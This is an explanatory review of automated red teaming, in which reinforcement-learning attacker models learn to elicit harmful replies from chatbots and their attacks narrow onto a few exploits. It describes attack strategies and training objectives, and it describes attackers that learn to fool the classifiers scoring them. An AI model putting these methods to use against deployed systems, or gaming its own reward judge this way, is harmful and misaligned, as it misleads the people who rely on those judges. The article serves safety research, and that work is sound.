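# Collapse of reinforcement-learning attackers onto a few exploits

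## How attackers are trained, and how a loss of variety is measured

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. People first red-teamed chatbots by hand. Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Since about 2022, developers have also trained a second language model to write the attacks. An attacker is a model trained to produce inputs that make another system, called the target, fail. The target is often a chatbot, but it can also be a text classifier, a program that checks mathematical solutions or a computer-controlled player in a video game.

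Many attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the attacker produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. In many experiments, the attacker succeeds more often while its attacks become more similar. Researchers commonly call this loss of variety collapse. How much collapse they find depends a good deal on what they count.

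### Why developers train attackers

A chatbot accepts far more possible inputs than people could ever try. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an early paper from DeepMind and New York University, gives the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft took down within 16 hours in 2016 after a few hostile users got it to post racist and sexual tweets. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the kind these users tried. Human testers are also expensive. The dataset of human attacks that Perez and colleagues used for comparison holds 2,598 conversation-opening questions, whereas their language model wrote half a million.

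Attacks are used to repair models as well as to find failures before release. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Perez and colleagues list several ways to use a known failure: block phrases that recur in harmful replies, delete the offending passages from the training data, add an example of good behaviour to the chatbot's instructions, or train the model to make the harmful reply less likely. A target that learns from the attacks it receives is called a defender. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one in *DiveR-CT* by pairing successful attacks with refusals and mixing in ordinary instructions so that the model would stay useful.

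Variety matters for both purposes. An attacker that triggers the same failure a thousand times has found only one failure, and a defender trained on a thousand near-copies of one attack gets little practice against other attacks.

### One step of training

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a training loop. The attacker is an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The target is a smaller chatbot model. At the start of a step, the attacker receives 96 harmful requests from a public benchmark and writes 16 attacks for each, 1,536 in all. Each attack is an attempt to phrase or frame the request so that the target complies. The attacks differ because the attacker samples them, drawing each word at random from the likely next words.

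The target then answers every attack. A judge, in this case a classifier built to recognise harmful compliance, marks each answer as a success or a failure, and that mark is the attacker's only reward.

The last step updates the attacker's parameters so that the words of successful attacks become more probable and those of failed attacks less probable. Each attack is weighted by its group-relative advantage, which compares its result with the average of the 16 attacks for the same request. If 3 of the 16 succeed, those 3 become more probable and the other 13 less probable. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the request contributes nothing to that update. The updated attacker then writes the next 1,536 attacks, and the loop repeats.

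An attack that the attacker never samples earns no reward, however well it would have worked. The reward also depends on a judge, which can make mistakes. The attack success rate, which most papers report first, is the share of attacks that a stated judge counts as successful. When Zhao and colleagues passed their attacks to a second classifier that had played no part in training, the attacker rewarded only for success did much worse than it had with the training classifier, because part of what it had learned was specific to that classifier's quirks.

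Other targets need a different judge, but the rest of the training loop stays much the same. In a video game, the score can serve as the judge. For a program that checks proofs or solutions, the attacker may be rewarded only if the checker accepts an answer known to be wrong.

### The objective

Training pushes the attacker towards a higher value of

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(x | w) / π₀(x | w) ) ]

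Here w is the prompt that the attacker receives, such as one of the 96 requests, x is the attack it writes, and y is the target's reply. The judge's score is r(x, y), which is 1 or 0 in Tava's runs. The attacker's current policy, π, is its probability distribution over outputs, so π(x | w) is the probability that it writes x when it receives w. π₀ is the fixed policy of the starting model. E denotes an average over prompts, attacks sampled from π, and the target's replies.

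The first term is therefore the expected reward, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The logarithm in the penalty compares an attack's probability under the current policy with its probability under the starting model. The average of that logarithm is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from the starting model.

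Suppose the starting model wrote a particular attack once in a thousand tries and the current policy writes it half the time. The ratio is 500, and its natural logarithm is about 6.2. With β at 0.1, each use of the attack incurs a penalty of 0.62, which is less than the reward of 1 for a guaranteed success. With β at 0.2, the penalty at that frequency is 1.24, which is more than the reward.

Perez and colleagues added the penalty to keep the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward output. They wrote the trade-off slightly differently, with a weight of α on the penalty and 1 − α on the reinforcement-learning term, and lowered α in steps, accepting less variety in exchange for more reward. Tava set the penalty's weight at 0.005. The weights in the two studies are not directly comparable because the studies used different reward scales and computed the loss differently.

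Neither term in the objective compares one attack with another. A policy that repeats a single attack that always succeeds gets an expected reward of 1, the same as a policy that spreads its output over a hundred such attacks. The KL penalty discourages repetition only indirectly, by keeping the attacker close to a starting model that happened to be more varied.

### What "collapse" can mean

An exploit is a class of attacks that succeed through the same weakness in the target. Strictly, collapse means that the attacker's outputs concentrate on a few exploits during training. If the attacker loses only some of its variety, "narrowing" is the better word. But researchers can seldom observe exploits directly, and they use "collapse" to mean at least three things.

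- **Repeated wording.** The attacker reuses the same phrases, or the same opening, with small changes.
- **Repeated strategy.** The words vary but the approach does not. Every attack might wrap the request in a piece of fiction, with new characters and a new plot each time.
- **Repeated use of one weakness.** The attacks may even look like different strategies, yet all of them pass through the same gap in the target's defences.

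Making an attacker vary its wording may not make it vary its strategy. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. Existing countermeasures mostly act on tokens, the words and word fragments a model builds text from, and the researchers found that these did not restore variety. One of them, a bonus for spreading probability across more of the possible next tokens, helped slightly but was hard to tune. They concluded that a fix probably needs a signal about strategy.

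### Three measures and four attacks

The usual measures are easiest to compare on a small invented case. In the table each letter stands for one word.

| Attack | Words | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c d e | fiction |
| 2 | a b c d f | fiction |
| 3 | g h i j k | fiction |
| 4 | l m n o p | translation |

**Self-BLEU** measures how much the word sequences in an attacker's outputs overlap. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is the geometric mean of the proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a text that also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU uses the attacker's other outputs as the references. Attack 1 shares four of its five words with attack 2, three of its four word pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two sequences of four. The product of these proportions is 1/5, and its fourth root is 0.67. Attack 2 scores the same. Attacks 3 and 4 share nothing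 with the others and score zero, so the average is 0.33. A higher value means more repetition, although Zhao and colleagues reverse the scale so that higher means more diverse.

**Embedding distance** is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. A separate model, called an encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For example, if attacks 1 and 2 are 0.05 apart, attack 3 is 0.10 from each of them, and attack 4 is 0.35 from all three, the mean over the six pairs is 0.22. Tava divides the trained attacker's mean distance by the untrained attacker's and calls the ratio attack diversity retention (ADR).

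**Strategy shares** are the fractions of attacks that fall under each named type, found by sorting and counting. Here, three quarters of the attacks use fiction and one quarter use translation. A companion study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), used seven types: hypothetical framing, format transformation, instruction override, contextual manipulation, role play, obfuscation and claims of authority.

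If training now replaces attack 2 with a paraphrase of attack 1 that shares no words with it, Self-BLEU drops to zero, which looks like a gain in variety. The embedding distances hardly change, and the strategy shares do not change at all.

### When the measures disagree

Real attackers produce the same kind of conflict. In two of the training runs that Tava traced, the mean embedding distance between attacks for the same request fell from 0.211 to about 0.11. Over the same period, a word-based measure, the share of three-word sequences that two attacks do not have in common, stayed within a few per cent of its early value. This measure could register little change because attacks for the same request had few such sequences in common to begin with. Yet in one of these runs, more than 80 per cent of the attacks came to begin with the same four words.

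Strategy shares and embedding distance can also give conflicting results about variety. In one of three earlier runs that Tava re-examined, the mix of strategies became more even, with the sum of the squared shares, an index of concentration, falling from 0.400 to 0.277. But attacks that used the same strategy for the same request became more similar, with the distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

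Zhao and colleagues' results show a starker reversal. An untrained attacker was about fourteen times as varied as one trained only for success when measured by self-BLEU (0.533 against 0.037 on their inverted scale), but less varied when measured by embedding distance (0.018 against 0.031). Some caution is due because both measures cover only successful attacks, and the untrained attacker succeeded about once in a thousand tries.

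Agreement between measures can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Perez and colleagues checked self-BLEU against three other statistics, and all four gave the same ranking of the six methods that used the larger model to write attacks. But all four are calculated from words and word sequences, so the check could not have revealed a change of strategy hidden by new wording.

Measured variety also depends on which attacks are included. *DiveR-CT* and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) report similarity among successful attacks, while ADR covers all valid ones. Tava found successful attacks closer together than the full set at every update examined, so the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable. Attack length also affects measured similarity. In Tava's companion study, pairs of long attacks were closer together than pairs of short ones even before training,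 and attacks tend to lengthen during training. The strategy labels in that study came from the same encoder as the distances. Each successful attack received the label of the nearest description, even when it combined several techniques, and no human checked the labels.

### What none of them counts

If the target learned to refuse only from examples of direct questions, the four invented attacks all work for the same reason, which is that none of them is a direct question. By the definition above, they are one exploit. That count can't be worked out from the self-BLEU of 0.33, the mean distance of 0.22 or the two strategy labels. Labels can also undercount exploits. Two attacks labeled as fiction might succeed for unrelated reasons, one because the target treats stories as harmless and the other because of its own length.

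To count weaknesses, a researcher has to find out why an attack works, for example by repairing a suspected fault and seeing which attacks then fail. Tava suggests a related test, scoring the same attacks against a different defender to learn whether their advantage comes from a weakness in the original one. Similarity measures are appealing largely because they need no such experiment, but they provide only indirect evidence about exploits.

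Experiments on attackers therefore need to establish what causes the narrowing and which weaknesses a defender keeps because the attacker stopped probing them. The cause could be the reward, the way attackers explore, changes in the defender, or partly the way diversity is measured. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range may explain why the defender handled unfamiliar attacks poorly. A falling diversity score can't settle this, so researchers would need to test the trained defender on attacks from another source.

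## Red teaming against text classifiers: the first reports, 2022 and 2023

Two early experiments used a text classifier as the judge, and in both the attacker became repetitive. Perez and colleagues, whose work DeepMind announced in February 2022, ended up with an attacker that asked fluent questions on one theme and often got offensive replies. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that kept repeating two words and got no toxic replies. Both groups described their attackers as collapsing or converging, but the attackers had learned different things. An attack can exploit a weakness in either the target or the classifier that scores the target's replies.

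### DeepMind's target and its four ways of writing questions

The target in 2022 was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. DeepMind made this chatbot from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, by putting a hand-written prompt before every conversation. The prompt described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and gave a sample dialogue. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. Each attack was a single question meant to open a conversation.

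Perez and colleagues trained a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, as the judge. This classifier estimated the probability that a reply was offensive, and a reply counted as offensive if that probability was at least 0.5. They trained it on data from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. On labelled conversations from that collection, it was right 84.5 per cent of the time.

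The simplest way to get questions was zero-shot generation, which uses no examples and no training. The researchers gave Gopher the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, which produced the half million questions. The classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7 per cent) as offensive, although the researchers had not asked for provocative questions in the heading.

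For few-shot generation, the researchers put five of those questions into the list as examples before Gopher continued it. They chose the examples at random but strongly favoured questions that had drawn offensive replies. A question whose reply had scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. For supervised learning, they trained Gopher to imitate the questions that had drawn offensive replies, and stopped after one pass through the data to preserve variety.

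Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the KL penalty was measured against that model, which was already less varied than the original Gopher. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. A borderline reply (r = 0.5) gave a reward of 0.69, while one rated almost certainly offensive (r = 0.99) gave 4.6, almost seven times as much. An output without a question mark received −3.

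### Success and variety at three KL weights

Perez and colleagues compared the four methods with the human-written questions from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, using the same number of questions from each source. In the table, α is the weight of the KL penalty, and self-BLEU runs from 0 (no repetition) to 100. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that are unique.

| Source of questions | Replies marked offensive | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
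|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human writers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At the highest KL weight, reinforcement learning reduced variety only slightly, and the attacker was a little more successful and a little more repetitive than the human writers. Most of the loss came at the next lower weight, where self-BLEU rose by 27.5 points. Lowering the weight again added only about 5 points, while success kept climbing. This looks like a threshold, but the paper reports one result for each weight, so chance variation between runs could have produced the jump.

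At α = 0.3, 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The sampling procedure discarded exact duplicates, so these questions were all different, and the attacker's raw output may have been even more repetitive.

No method scored highest on both variety and difficulty, measured as the share of replies that were offensive. Perez and colleagues describe zero-shot generation, few-shot generation, reinforcement learning and the human questions as a Pareto frontier, meaning none of them beat another on both measures. Supervised learning is not on the frontier because the human questions were both harder and more varied. The researchers recommended using the methods together, some for coverage and others to imitate a determined adversary.

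The frontier depends partly on how variety is measured. Perez and colleagues also calculated entropy, which is higher when a set of questions spreads its word sequences more evenly. By that measure the human questions were the most varied, at 9.25 against 9.20 for zero-shot generation. They then surpassed zero-shot, few-shot and supervised generation in both variety and difficulty, and only the reinforcement-learning questions were more difficult.

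Results from a smaller attacker, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, complicate the trade-off. The researchers made its few-shot generation favour successful examples more and more strongly. Offensive replies rose from 4.3 per cent with zero-shot generation to 13.4 per cent, apparently without a loss of diversity, since self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. But the share of questions that the classifier marked as offensive in themselves rose from 4.8 to 36.1 per cent, so the attacker had shifted towards rude questions in a way that self-BLEU did not capture.

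### The weakness behind the invisible questions

The theme of invisibility was already present in the zero-shot questions, which were generated without reinforcement learning. The researchers sorted these questions into 100 clusters to see why the chatbot failed. One cluster contained questions about being invisible, stealing without being caught, and a day without rules. These questions share the premise that the chatbot can misbehave without consequences, and the chatbot tended to go along with it.

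Other zero-shot conversations point to the same weakness. When asked to choose a superpower, the chatbot sometimes chose invisibility and said it could then spy on people. Of the replies that mentioned invisibility, the classifier marked 46.3 per cent as offensive. The rest passed, so the word alone was not enough to trigger the classifier.

This is decent evidence that the attacker had found a real fault in the chatbot. It is harder to say how serious the fault is, because a remark about spying is mild compared with the insults and sexual content that the chatbot also produced. The 42.3 per cent figure came from the same classifier that supplied the reward, and the paper reports no human check of it. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier can raise many false alarms, in which case people or other classifiers should confirm its findings.

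The researchers had already found that their classifier relied on an irrelevant cue. It initially marked 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as offensive as it did the chatbot's replies. In its training conversations the human provocateur had always spoken first, so the classifier had learned to associate odd-numbered turns with offence. Adding a greeting before each question, which moved the question to the second turn, cut the number of flagged questions by a factor of 3.5. The fault affected the scores for questions, not the scores used as reward, but it shows that a classifier with respectable accuracy can respond to something other than a message's content.

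The varied zero-shot questions revealed most of the kinds of failure found in the chatbot, although their success rate was 3.7 per cent. Besides the misbehaviour cluster, they exposed vulgar replies to questions about embarrassing moments and favourite things. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never occurred in the human dataset. The same half million questions also elicited 1,709 replies that copied at least 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data, a failure that the offensiveness classifier could not have rewarded. An attacker that asked mostly about invisibility would have had few chances to find these failures.

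### Building the classifier first

Casper and colleagues objected to starting with a ready-made classifier. They argued that if a developer can already recognise harmful text automatically, the developer can filter it out of the training data or the model's outputs, and red teaming adds little. They therefore set out to red-team a model "from scratch", with only a general idea of what its failures might look like.

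The researchers first sample many of the target's outputs, group them by similarity, and draw evenly from the groups so that rare kinds of output are represented. People label this sample, and the researchers train five classifiers on the labels. An attacker then learns to write prompts whose continuations the classifiers score as harmful. In both experiments, the attacker was GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

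The reward combined the classifiers' confidence that the target's output was harmful with a diversity term, calculated from the distances between the embeddings of the prompts in the same training batch. The term is zero if every prompt in the batch is identical and grows as the embeddings get farther apart. Unlike the KL penalty, it depends on how much the attacks differ from one another, not on whether they make sense.

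### Toxic text from GPT-2-xl

The first target was GPT-2-xl, a text-continuation model with 1.5 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues sampled 80,000 sentences from it. To make the results measurable, they used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers, and it marked fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences as toxic. The researchers added paraphrases to balance the data, then trained their own classifiers on it. These correctly identified 76 per cent of toxic sentences and over 99 per cent of non-toxic ones.

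They then trained the attacker in two independent runs. Across the two runs, the stand-in classifier marked an average of 31 per cent of GPT-2-xl's continuations as toxic. The continuations printed in the paper are plainly offensive, so the attacks did expose a flaw in the target. The reward also came from a different classifier, although the stand-in had labelled that classifier's training data and the two probably shared some errors.

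The prompts were much less fluent than Gopher's questions and repeated words and phrases in a pattern specific to each run. In the printed samples, one run strung together clauses about what men and women tell each other, while the other opened most prompts with the same word and moved on to police officers or gay people. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some collapse remained even with the diversity term. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced rewards for novelty, described a similar problem in reinforcement-learning attackers in general.

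 The attacks worked, in that paper's account, but covered too little of the range of prompts that can draw an unwanted reply.

### Removing the diversity term

Casper and colleagues then trained the attacker without the diversity term. Its prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the resulting continuations counted as toxic.

This collapse is odd because the attacker lost its variety without gaining any success. One possible explanation is that the classifiers that gave the reward scored the repetitive prompts highly, even though the continuations were harmless. Another is that training broke down, and the attacker drifted into repetition without finding an exploit. The paper reports the toxicity rate but not the reward these prompts earned, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

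The researchers repeated the ablation, in which they removed one component to see what it contributed, with a second target, GPT-3. Of 100 sampled prompts, 61 were identical, each a string of politicians' names followed by a fragment of a headline. The researchers reported no success rate for these prompts.

Casper and colleagues concluded that the diversity term was necessary to avoid collapse. Their attackers became severely repetitive without it against two different targets, which supports this conclusion. But they do not say how many times they ran each ablation, and their main runs showed that two attempts with the same settings can settle on different patterns. Their results are therefore good evidence that the term can help, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker would collapse without it.

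### False statements and three different scorers

The experiment with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, shows attacks on the scorer most clearly. The aim was to elicit false statements. Casper and colleagues prompted the model for interesting facts, filtered out text that did not resemble a factual claim, and had two people label each of 20,000 statements by whether a typical person would know it to be true or false. After looking at the outputs, the researchers added a third label, "neither", for opinions, vague remarks and obscure facts. In the resulting dataset, CommonClaim, 60 per cent of the statements were labelled true, 22 per cent false and 18 per cent neither.

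For comparison, they trained some classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims, and others on ChatGPT's labels for the same 20,000 statements. They trained attackers against all three sets of classifiers, using the diversity term. The middle columns below give the share of text that each set of classifiers scored as false.

| Source of labels | GPT-3 statements before the attack | Continuations of the attacker's prompts | What the attacker elicited |
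|---|---|---|---|
| People (CommonClaim) | 30% | 74% | Political claims, often garbled |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Abuse and descriptions of violence |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or strings resembling computer code |

The attack on the CREAK classifiers had the highest success rate but failed at its purpose. It elicited text that was mostly neither true nor false, because it made no real claim, and the classifiers, which had only two labels, labelled it "false". The problem was visible before the attacker exploited it, since the classifiers had also labelled 61 per cent of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, compared with 22 per cent for people.

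A third label was not enough to solve the problem, since the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels had one too. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels on only 54 per cent of the statements. On held-out examples, the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels recognised 63 per cent of the statements labelled false, and those trained on human labels only 44 per cent, each measured against its own source of labels. Ordinary accuracy tests would therefore not have identified the weaker classifiers, because held-out examples contain little of the unusual text that an attacker searches for and a classifier gets wrong.

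Scoring the outputs with another classifier did reveal the problem. The CommonClaim classifiers did not label the printed samples from the CREAK and ChatGPT runs as false.

Even the CommonClaim result is less secure than it looks. In both runs, the attacker produced prompts about American politics, often mentioning Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia. Casper and colleagues found hardly any political statements in the labelled data. Among those labelled false, none mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. They inferred that the classifiers had generalised correctly to political misinformation they had not seen in training. But with so few political examples to learn from, the classifiers may instead have tended to label political text "false" whether or not it was. Many of the printed continuations are too broken to be true or false. The researchers report no human labels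 for them, and the 74 per cent figure comes from the same classifiers that gave the reward.

### What each kind of exploit is worth

A success rate doesn't show whether an attacker has settled on a question about invisibility or on a string of words that happens to confuse the classifier. To tell them apart, someone has to read the target's replies or check them with an independent scorer. In Gopher's case, the reply showed a chatbot accepting a bad premise, and a developer could respond by adding examples in which the chatbot rejects such premises. When a classifier mistakes abuse for a false claim, the classifier needs fixing, because training GPT-3 on that abuse as an example of falsehood would not make the model more accurate.

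The diversity term does not protect against this second problem. The CREAK and ChatGPT runs included it, and it can reward an attacker for finding several different ways to mislead the scorer. A fluent attack is not necessarily genuine either, although the fluent questions to Gopher were at least easy for a person to check.

### Tests that neither group ran

Neither group repeated its runs often enough to measure how much chance contributes to the narrowing. Perez and colleagues report one result for each KL weight. Casper and colleagues ran their main conditions twice, which showed that the chosen pattern can change from run to run, but not how many patterns an attacker would find over many runs. If different runs reliably found different weaknesses, a developer could recover some of the lost variety by training several attackers.

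Both papers also describe the attacker only at the end of training, so they do not show when its variety fell or whether success rose at the same time. Casper and colleagues report sample prompts and a count of duplicates but no overall diversity score, so their results cannot be compared with Gopher's self-BLEU figures.

Neither group retrained the target on the attacks. Perez and colleagues proposed training attacker and target jointly, to fix each new failure in turn, and Casper and colleagues listed training on the attacks as one possible use of their attacker. Without such an experiment, no one can know whether a Gopher chatbot trained on thousands of questions about invisibility would also have learned to handle a question about a day without rules.

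## Attackers rewarded for novelty or trained on many goals

When Casper and colleagues removed the diversity term from their reward, their attacker's prompts shrank to little more than two words. Other researchers have added different terms to the reward, replaced part of it with a threshold, or given the attacker thousands of goals instead of one. They wanted better attackers, but each change also tests an explanation of collapse. A reward for novelty should restore variety if attackers narrow because the reward counts only success, and adding goals should restore it if they narrow because they have only one.

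### A reward for novelty

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts from two conjectures. The first is that maximising reward makes the policy almost deterministic. The second is that the usual objective doesn't direct the attacker towards new attacks, even if its policy stays random. The researchers added a term to the objective for the first conjecture and two for the second:

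J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(x | w) / π₀(x | w) ) − λ₀ · log π(x | w) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x) ]

The first two terms are the reward for success and the KL penalty. The third, the entropy bonus, is larger for attacks that the policy rarely writes, so it favours a policy that spreads its output widely. The last two are the novelty rewards, which compare the new attack x with X, the collection of all attacks written so far in training. B₁ is minus the self-BLEU score of x against that collection, summed over several sequence lengths. B₂ does the same for meaning:

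B₂(x) = − Σ cos( φ(x), φ(x′) ), summed over every x′ in X

Here φ(x) is the embedding of x. An attacker that chose at random among ten attacks would keep earning its entropy bonus, but its novelty rewards would fall as it repeated the attacks.

In the first experiment, the attacker and the target were both GPT-2 models with 137 million parameters. The attacker added a few words to a truncated film review, and a classifier scored the target's continuation for toxicity. Over three runs, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded about as often as one trained by plain reinforcement learning, which uses only the reward for success and the KL penalty, but its attacks were much more varied in wording and meaning. Against models trained to follow instructions, including the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, its attacks were more varied and more successful at every toxicity threshold. Plain reinforcement learning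 had therefore missed attacks that would have scored well on its own objective.

The MIT team also tested a reward for variety in the target's replies, but it did little to make the attacks more varied. They attribute this method to Casper and colleagues, who calculated their variety reward from the prompts instead, so the result isn't evidence against their version.

### A threshold instead of a maximum

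Zhao and colleagues questioned whether an attacker should maximise the unsafe score. They argue that a reply rated 0.96 is hardly more useful to a red team than one rated 0.83, especially since the score often reflects the classifier's confidence. Their method, DiveR-CT, maximises the novelty terms while requiring the average unsafe score to reach a chosen threshold.

The training algorithm enforces the condition with an adjustable weight on the unsafe score. The weight rises while the average is below the threshold and falls once the average has passed it. Because the condition applies to the average, a very high score can offset a low one. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, an attack that scores 0.99 offsets one that scores 0.41.

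Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on a small instruction-following version of GPT-2, with three runs per setting. In the table, higher scores mean more variety. The weight listed for the curiosity method is the weight on the unsafe score.

| Attacker | Success | Variety of wording (inverted self-BLEU) | Variety of meaning (embedding distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
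| Curiosity, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 |

The curiosity terms made by far the largest difference, raising the variety of meaning more than elevenfold while lowering success by less than two percentage points. Reducing the pressure to succeed did much less. When the weight on the unsafe score fell from 1.0 to 0.3, success dropped by about half and the wording became more varied, but the variety of meaning did not change. DiveR-CT did better than the curiosity method at each level of success, though by a much smaller margin. No run used the threshold without novelty rewards, so the table can't show the threshold's effect on its own.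 A threshold alone would still let the attacker repeat one adequate attack.

The advantage of an adjustable weight was clearer against harder targets. When Zhao and colleagues switched to two safety-trained chatbots from Meta's Llama family, the curiosity method kept its variety but its success rate fell sharply. With fixed weights, an attacker can keep collecting novelty rewards after success becomes difficult.

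These experiments measure the variety of all the attacks written during training, about half a million per run in DiveR-CT's main comparison. An attacker that used one trick for a while and then moved on to the next would look varied in the total but narrow at any given moment, so a varied total doesn't show that the finished attacker is varied. The total is still what matters to someone collecting attacks to train a defender, and Zhao and colleagues say that their main product is the data, not the policy. GPT-2 defenders tuned on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted three sets of outside attacks better than those tuned on the curiosity method's attacks, and plain reinforcement learning produced the least useful data.

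The printed examples also suggest that some attacks exploited the classifier's errors. Against the Llama models, several of the plain attacker's successes were refusals that the classifier gave toxicity scores of 64 to 83 per cent. The curiosity and DiveR-CT attackers drew joking replies about pigs and zombies that scored above 95 per cent, so some of their added variety was in ways to mislead the classifier.

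### Whether novelty rewards wear out

Zhao and colleagues also claim that the curiosity method's reward for new meanings stagnates as the history of attacks grows. They treat the reward as the negative of the average similarity between a new attack and all t earlier ones. If the next attack is nearly identical to the new one, its reward is at most about 2/(t + 1) lower than the new one's, and this difference approaches zero as t grows.

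Suppose an attack has a similarity of 0.1 to every earlier attack, so its reward is −0.1. If the attacker repeats it when the history holds 10,000 attacks, including the original, the average similarity is (9,999 × 0.1 + 1) / 10,000, and the reward is −0.10009. An attacker that has found one unusual attack can therefore keep repeating it and receive nearly the full novelty reward each time.

DiveR-CT compares each attack only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. In the same example, the first repeat has one neighbour at similarity 1 and fifteen at 0.1, so its reward drops to about −0.16. After 16 copies, all 16 neighbours are copies and the reward is close to its minimum of −1.

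The argument holds for a single repeat, but many repeats eventually incur a penalty. Training in these experiments produced attacks in batches of 256, and ten batches of copies would raise the average similarity in the example from 0.10 to about 0.28. The curiosity method's other novelty reward, which is based on wording, also penalises exact copies.

The experimental support is modest. When Zhao and colleagues ran DiveR-CT with the whole history instead of the 16 neighbours, the mean embedding distance rose slightly, from 0.391 to 0.411, while the variety of wording fell from 0.834 to 0.792. They point out that the whole-history reward optimises the mean distance, and the other three diversity measures were all better with 16 neighbours. Most of the differences between the two versions are about as large as the variation between runs. Stagnation may slow the search for new attacks, but the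 curiosity method had already recovered most of the variety despite it.

### Thousands of goals

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) changed both the goals and the reward in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first produces a long list of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing dataset of human attacks. The attacker then learns to write an effective attack for whichever goal it receives.

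Each goal consists of an instruction and a criterion. The instruction goes into the attacker's prompt with a sample attack, which is usually ineffective. The criterion becomes a yes-or-no question about the target's reply, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. Another language model answers the question, and its probability of "yes" is the reward. Each goal therefore has its own reward without needing a trained classifier.

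The attacker gets a second reward for staying close to the sample attack. The samples differ from goal to goal, so an attacker that stays close to them can't give the same answer to every prompt.

Even so, Beutel and colleagues found that attacks with different goals could follow one pattern. Two of their examples concern unrelated kinds of harm, but both ask for a satirical opinion piece. They therefore had the attacker make five attempts in a row at each goal. After each attempt it learned whether the attack had worked, and from the second attempt onwards it received a reward for differing from the most similar earlier one:

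R = 1 − max sim( p_now, p_earlier )

In this formula, p is an attack and sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. In the full method, the researchers first removed from each embedding the part that the goals in the batch could explain, so that the remainder would mostly reflect style or tactics. They multiplied the rewards so that the attacker couldn't make up for failure on one by excelling at another. They also penalised length, because the attacker could otherwise raise its diversity score by adding irrelevant text.

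### Separating the goals from the other rewards

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. In the first of two tasks, the attacker tried to elicit unsafe replies, and OpenAI's moderation classifier determined whether it had succeeded. For every method except the untrained model, the results below are averages over three trained attackers, each making ten attempts at held-out goals. Both variety columns are based on embedding distance, and the last one excludes variety explained by the goals.

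| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with a sample attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal rewards and closeness to samples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with five attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with five attempts rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

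Plain reinforcement learning removed more than 90% of the untrained model's variety. The goal and sample rewards together restored part of it but lowered the success rate by seven points. Rewarding differences between attempts restored more of the variety. The curiosity results are the least certain because the success rate had an error margin of 42 points across the three runs.

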